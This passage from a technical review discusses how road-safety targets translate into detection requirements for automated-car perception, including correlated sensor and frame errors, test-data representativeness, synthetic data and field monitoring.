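The version trained on driving rules was better at detecting relevant objects but worse at detecting irrelevant ones. The more dangerous detector could therefore have scored higher on a general accuracy measure dominated by irrelevant objects. The rule-trained version's advantage on relevant objects was largest in fog, although neither version had been trained in fog.

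The violation scores add squared collision speeds to missing metres of distance and other quantities, so they are not injury rates, and a score of 129 has no direct meaning on the road. The test also took place in a simulator with a simple controller for braking and acceleration. Fan and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change which detector looks better, but weighting cannot determine how many serious errors are acceptable. To decide that, developers still need a crash limit and the exposure data that Salay and colleagues put into their chain.

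### A sign, a pedestrian and a whole scene

A road-safety target can be turned into a detection rate for stop signs. They stay in one place, have a standard shape and call for one response. Engineers can count them on a map, calculate the necessary detection distance, and measure how often the complete perception system fails to recognise one in time. The requirement should be a failure rate per sign. Per-frame recall can help designers meet it, but only tests on complete approaches to a sign can show that they have. A real project could obtain the values missing from the BSI example.

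A pedestrian in plain view is a similar problem, but many pedestrians are not. If a car is travelling at 30 km/h and a person is visible from 50 metres away, the camera takes about 60 images before the car reaches them. If the person instead steps out from behind a van one second before the car arrives, braking takes up about half of the remaining distance, so the detector gets four images at most. Pai's rule of six detections would be useless in the second case, and the same recall gives very different protection in the two cases.

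A developer can still derive a separate requirement for each situation, such as an encounter with a child, a wheelchair user or a person in unusual clothes. The calculation depends on how often each situation occurs, and those frequencies are less well known than the number of stop signs. The result is a table of failure rates per encounter, which no single recall figure can replace, and each entry needs its own test data.

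The translation does not work for a whole scene, because engineers would have to list every combination of traffic and perception errors that could cause a crash, including pairs of small errors that are harmful only together, such as a missed obstacle and a misplaced lane. BMW could attempt such a list for motorway traffic jams. In a city, the term that Salay and colleagues left without a value could be larger than all the others combined. A calculation can still show which known errors contribute most to the risk, and so where better detection would help most, but it cannot give a recall figure at which the whole car would be safe.

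## Whether errors are independent and test data representative

A developer who has derived a maximum failure rate for each kind of encounter still has to show that the car stays below it. These rates are usually too low to test directly. Engineers therefore measure each sensor's miss rate separately and multiply the results, or measure the error rate on single images and calculate how often too many images would fail together. Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent, and both methods need test data that resemble real driving conditions.

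### Three sensors and a shared cause

BMW's three-sensor example, in which the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, shows how much independence is worth. With the imaginary miss and success that Werling and colleagues add to each result, the estimated miss probabilities are p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails if at least two miss:

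P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term is needed because the first three count a miss by all three sensors three times. The calculation requires roughly 99% less data than testing only the complete system.

Engineers cannot tell from the totals whether two sensors missed the same pedestrian, so they have to compare the misses encounter by encounter. If the second sensor's only miss coincided with one of the third's, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters. The same estimation method then gives a failure rate of 2/1,002, about 180 times the rate calculated earlier.

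Now suppose a shared cause makes the system miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. A lorry might throw dirt over all three sensors, or a bug in shared software might discard the pedestrian after every sensor has detected it. The total failure rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the original figure, and about nine in ten failures now come from the shared cause. Cutting each sensor's own miss rate to a tenth would reduce the total by only about a tenth.

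The test would probably not reveal the problem, because 1,000 encounters have a 90% chance of containing no shared failure. To show with 95% confidence that shared failures are rarer than one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 encounters without one. To show that they are no more common than the independent failures, it would need about 270,000, which would eliminate the saving.

Reliability engineers often model shared causes with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that they assume will affect all the redundant components at once. If each sensor misses two pedestrians in 1,000, a beta factor of just 5% means that shared causes make all the sensors miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. Werling and colleagues mention this model but point out that failures are too rare to estimate the factor well.

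### Scenes that are hard for every sensor

A shared cause, such as rain or an unusual posture, may also just make detection harder for every sensor. Mario Berk and colleagues have used a beta-binomial model for such dependent sensors. Each encounter has its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1). The sensors miss independently within an encounter, but a difficult encounter raises the miss probability for all of them, so their misses coincide more often than they would by chance.

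The model needs the average miss probability, μ, and the correlation between the misses of any two sensors, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the sensors always miss together. The probability that two particular sensors both miss is μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). With μ = 0.002, the average in BMW's example, the two-of-three vote fails this often:

| Correlation between sensors | Failures of the vote per encounter | Compared with independence |
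|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| 0.01 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 45 times |
| 0.24 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 90 times |
| 0.6 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 150 times |

A single sensor misses at a rate of 2 × 10⁻³, so at a correlation of 0.6 the vote hardly reduces misses. The model treats the sensors as interchangeable, although darkness affects a camera far more than a radar. The correlation also has to be estimated from joint misses, and a short test contains few or none.

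If engineers know the cause, they can split the data by condition and estimate a miss rate for each, as Werling and colleagues recommend. Suppose heavy spray affects 1% of encounters, and each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in spray but only 0.1% otherwise. Each sensor's overall miss rate is about 0.2%, but the vote fails in 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, nearly always in spray. A random sample of 1,000 encounters would include only about ten in spray, so the engineers would have to stage more spray encounters.

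This works only for identified causes. In one of BMW's examples with artificial data, known conditions explain about 48% of the variation in a sensor's detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the rest enters the simulation as independent noise. If part of that noise has an unlisted cause that also affects another sensor, the simulation underestimates joint failures. Werling and colleagues recognize this problem and advise engineers to model even weak influences that affect several channels. They also describe leftover errors in a camera's position and speed estimates that remain correlated.

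### Joint errors in trained networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) ran experiments on how strongly networks' errors coincide. They trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small colour photographs. They varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the method for setting initial weights, and repeated each combination ten times.

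When two networks shared training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate data reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. In the most diverse pair, each network misread about 10% of letters. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same letter about 1% of the time, but at the measured correlation this happens about 6.5% of the time.

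The errors overlapped most where the networks were most certain. When the researchers sorted the images by the networks' combined uncertainty, the correlation was close to 1 in the most certain group and between about 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain. Some of the shared errors may come from wrong labels, which make correct predictions count as errors for every network. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a similar network to correct a confident error.

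Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the networks' errors more independent by penalising shared errors during training. For letters, a mild penalty raised the pair's joint accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to 72%. In a group of five networks trained separately on the same data, all five were wrong at once on about 4% of letters. If their errors were independent, this would happen on only a few letters in a million.

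Giving the networks different views helped more. When the researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles, a rough imitation of different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.24. At least three of the five networks were right in 82% of cases, compared with the 90% expected if their errors were independent.

These tasks are far simpler than detecting pedestrians, and two views of a digit differ less than a camera image and a radar reflection. The individual networks were also wrong much more often than a production sensor should be. The experiments therefore cannot show how correlated the errors of BMW's channels are, but they undermine the assumption that separate training is enough to make errors independent, and they support using different sensors and training data.

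Even a small correlation matters when the target is low. If two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 raises their joint misses from one to 11 in a million encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues express this as

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

where p is each channel's miss rate. The full benefit requires ρ to be about as small as p. Their estimate of the images needed to show that automated cars are much safer than German drivers illustrates the effect. In the most favourable case, a direct test takes 1.5 trillion labelled images, at a labelling cost of more than a trillion euros. Two independent channels reduce the number to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it again to 37 billion.

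Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Showing that ρ is below 0.001 takes about 2.7 million encounters by the formula in the paper, compared with three million for a direct test of the one-in-a-million target. A developer can still use physics and design to argue that the errors are independent, but the separate tests alone do not prove that the combined miss rate equals the product of the individual miss rates.

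Comparing sensors in customers' cars could provide more data without the cost of labelling. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) applies a method from medical testing to the status reports of a production lane-keeping system. The method uses the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests to estimate how often they are right, without a reference result. The basic version assumes that errors are independent. If every sensor misses the same pedestrian, their agreement wrongly suggests that the road is empty. Statisticians have extended the method to dependent errors, but a team then has to make assumptions about how the errors depend on each other.

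### Consecutive images

The same problem arises within a single camera. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses an object in one will often miss it in the other.

In Pai's aircraft example, the system overlooks a "No Entry" sign if the network misses it in at least seven of 12 images. The network may miss it in a tenth of images, and the target is 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign. The beta-binomial model also works for images, and it gives these results:

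| Relation between the 12 images | Chance of overlooking the sign |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻³ |
| All succeed or fail together | 0.1 |

A correlation of 0.01 between errors on different images uses up nearly all of Pai's safety margin, and a correlation of 0.1 raises the failure rate to 40 times the target. If all the images fail together, the miss rate stays at 0.1, so the rule of six detections gives no protection.

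Gottschalk and colleagues assume, as a rough rule, that images taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 17 metres between the first and the twelfth image, so the 12 images amount to roughly two independent looks at the sign. If each look is six images that succeed or fail together, the system misses the sign only when both looks fail, which happens 1% of the time.

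The calculation by Salay and colleagues for approaches to a stopped car is just as sensitive to whether errors are independent. Treating up to 55 frames as independent gave at most about one dangerous approach in 10,000. If all the frames of an approach failed together, the measured miss rate of 5.2% per frame would mean one dangerous approach in 19.

Real misses come in runs, as the motorway recordings of Oboril and colleagues and the 16-second miss in the CARIAD and Freiburg study show. If misses were independent, a detector that missed one frame in ten would have a one in ten billion chance of missing any given ten frames in a row. The recordings and the 16-second miss are individual cases, so they show that runs occur but do not give a correlation that engineers could put into the formula.

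Counting whole encounters is safer, as in the test of about 15,000 signs that would verify Pai's target directly. Extra images of the same encounter then add little to the sample size. Nearly all of SMIRK's 209,000 test images showed one of three simulated people, so they covered many distances and positions but very few pedestrians.

### From 99.5% to 98.76%

Even if test encounters are independent, they must also resemble those on the road. In an example by Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), a network passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, which gives a recall of 99.5%. Because the sample is large, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 99.4% to 99.6%, and far above the target of 98%. But three in 1,000 labels are wrong, and it is doubtful whether the images represent the road. Accounting for both problems lowers the estimate to 98.76% and the lower confidence bound to below the target.

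The calculation uses subjective logic, a way of reasoning with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain how it applies to test results. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

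The expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. The calculation then discounts this first opinion using a second one, about how far the test can be trusted. It multiplies both belief and disbelief in the test result by the belief that the evidence is sound, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty.

The formulas reproduce the 98.76% if the labels are judged from a check of 1,000, and representativeness gets a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01:

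| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| With doubts about labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% |
| With doubts about representativeness | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% |

The final opinion is as uncertain as one based on a test of about 130 images, and its lower 95% bound is about 96.3%. More images of the same kind would hardly change this, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the doubts about the data.

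The method can be stricter than the doubts about the labels and test data seem to justify, and its 96.3% bound on recall should not be read as a measured failure rate. Three wrong labels in 1,000 means about 120 in the whole test set. If each concealed a miss, recall would still be 99.2%. If a further 1% of encounters were unlike the test data and the detector failed in all of them, recall would be about 98.2%, so even this worst case is above the bound. Herd and Burton acknowledge that the method still needs empirical work to show how well its distributions match the actual uncertainty.

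In their own example, a network found 470 of 480 roadworks signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the small sample gives a lower bound of 95.6%. They then lower this to 94% to account for errors in the network's confidence scores. This second step is debatable, since poor confidence scores do not change how many signs the network missed in the test.

Coverage of driving conditions had a much larger effect. Herd and Burton suggest listing combinations of conditions, such as night, wet road and fog, and counting how many of them appear in the data. The lower bound fell to 91% with 99% coverage and to 70% with 90% coverage. The count gives every combination equal weight, however common it is on the road, and can include only conditions someone has listed. The method is therefore more useful for finding which doubt matters most than for deciding whether a detector has passed.

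### Why random sampling leaves rare conditions in place

Suppose a detector always fails in a condition that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. A random sample of 40,000 encounters has a 67% chance of containing no example. The team would need about 300,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the condition at least once. The condition adds 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate, nearly as much as the total for the three-sensor vote in BMW's example.

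There may be many such conditions. If there are 1,000, each occurring once in a million encounters, the car meets one about once every 1,000 encounters. A random sample of 40,000 encounters would contain about 40 failures, so it would estimate the overall failure rate correctly. But if the developers then fixed the car's response to every condition they had found, about 960 conditions would remain and the failure rate would fall by only about 4%.

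Sampling from the wrong roads biases the estimate itself. Salay and colleagues estimated the frequency of crowded scenes from their test set and added a margin for the set's limited size, but that margin does not allow for a city with busier streets. Crowded scenes contributed nearly nine tenths of their upper limit on dangerous events, so the limit would almost double in a city where such scenes were twice as common.

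A team can instead measure how often a condition occurs separately from how well the car handles it. In Werling and colleagues' method, customers' cars record how far other vehicles intrude into the lane, at what angle and at what speed, and the team re-enacts 1,000 such encounters on a test track. The team samples the encounters from the joint distribution of these measurements, so that rare combinations appear in the same proportion as in the recordings. Anything the cars do not record, such as the other vehicle's colour or load, can still differ between the track and the road.

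Estimates based on how often situations occur naturally do not hold when someone interferes deliberately. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an attacker who puts an object in front of the car, chosen because nothing like it was in the network's training data. Such an object may be very rare in ordinary traffic, but the attacker decides when it appears. The researchers rate this risk as high and suggest more varied training data and detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but they do not measure how much either would help.

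### Synthetic data and tests in new conditions

Simulated images let developers create as many rare scenes as they like, with exact labels and without endangering anyone. Developers can also change one thing at a time, which real recordings seldom allow. If a detector finds a pedestrian in clear air but misses the same pedestrian in fog, the fog caused the miss.

Simulator tests show that the loss can be large. YOLOv4 failed in nearly a third of Yang and Wang's harder runs, and fog more than quadrupled the violation score of a detector that Fan and colleagues trained on box accuracy. Neither experiment measures how much a detector loses in real fog, because the simulated conditions were chosen to be difficult and the violation score does not measure recall.

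A simulator cannot show how often fog occurs on real roads, and it contains only the objects that someone has modelled. Gottschalk and colleagues list the limited number of modelled objects and the limited variety of surroundings among the remaining gaps. They suggest making simulated images more realistic with generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Mathematical results show that such a system can learn the correct conversion if data and network capacity are unlimited, but in real projects both are limited.

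Developers therefore need some real encounters to check a simulator's results. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in simulated fog and 12% in real fog, developers may still be able to use the simulator to compare detectors, but they cannot use the 5% figure in a risk budget. A large synthetic test also gives a misleadingly narrow confidence interval, because the interval does not account for differences between the simulated scenes and the road.

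### What survives retraining

Developers can keep some of their evidence when they retrain a detector, because the frequency of pedestrians, rain and blocked lanes does not depend on the network, and neither do the labels of recorded scenes. Werling and colleagues store the raw sensor data from track tests with the true positions of objects. They run each new software version on these recordings to measure its miss rates without repeating the drives.

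A new camera limits the reuse of old recordings, because they do not show what the new camera would have seen. Repeated use can also make the score improve more than performance on the road, because developers who see the same failures after every release tend to correct those particular scenes. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping validation data separate and restricting the development team's access to it. The validation set also needs new encounters from time to time, since its results influence decisions even if the developers never see the images.

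A new version of a detector can make different errors from the old one even if its average performance is unchanged. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and the new one finds 60 of those but misses 60 others. Recall stays at 99%, but if the new misses are mostly children, the car has become more dangerous. Developers therefore have to compare the two versions encounter by encounter and within each important group.

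Evidence of independence may go out of date even sooner, because it concerns a particular combination of networks. In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, sharing training data raised the correlation between errors more than any other change. If a company adds difficult scenes from its fleet to every channel's training data, each channel could improve while their remaining errors become more alike. The team should therefore measure joint misses again after retraining, even when every channel has passed its own test.

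### When the road changes

A network's error rate on the road can rise even if the network doesn't change. If it misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, and a tenth of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is 0.29%. If the operator extends the service into the evening and the share of encounters at night rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 0.67%. The team can calculate this without a new test if it measured the two conditions separately. It can't calculate the effect of a new type of scooter that appears in no test set.

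Causal models of the operating domain make such recalculation easier. Werling and colleagues connect conditions, sensor performance, braking and injuries in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each arrow. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery.

Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h responds in half a second. It needs about 28 metres to stop on a dry road and 43 metres on a wet one. Rain also cuts its detection distance from 50 metres to 30. The car could still stop in time if only one of these distances changed, but the two changes together cause a collision. A model that draws stopping distance and detection distance independently would produce this combination too rarely, whereas one that treats rain as their common cause would produce it as often as it rains that hard.

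The evidence for causal models consists mainly of worked examples, and Werling and colleagues publish no figures comparing predicted joint failures with observed ones. A causal diagram also contains only the causes that the people drawing it include. But it makes their assumptions easier to criticise and shows the team which frequencies to update when traffic changes.

Field monitoring can find causes missing from the diagram. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each spend 100 hours a year in traffic-jam mode would meet a partly blocked lane 20,000 times a year if each car met one every 50 hours, as in BMW's example. A shared failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 encounters would then happen about twice a year. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably have missed it, but field monitoring can find it only after customers are using the cars.

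Monitoring works best when one channel detects what the others miss, because the disagreement leaves a record. If all the sensors miss an object, the car may record only a collision, sudden braking by a driver, or nothing. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest running recordings through a stronger network, or a group of them, and treating the output as a provisional reference. Developers would compare its disagreements with the car's network against known errors on a smaller, hand-labelled set. The stronger network may miss the same things as the car's, so some of the hand-labelled recordings should be ones on which the networks agree.
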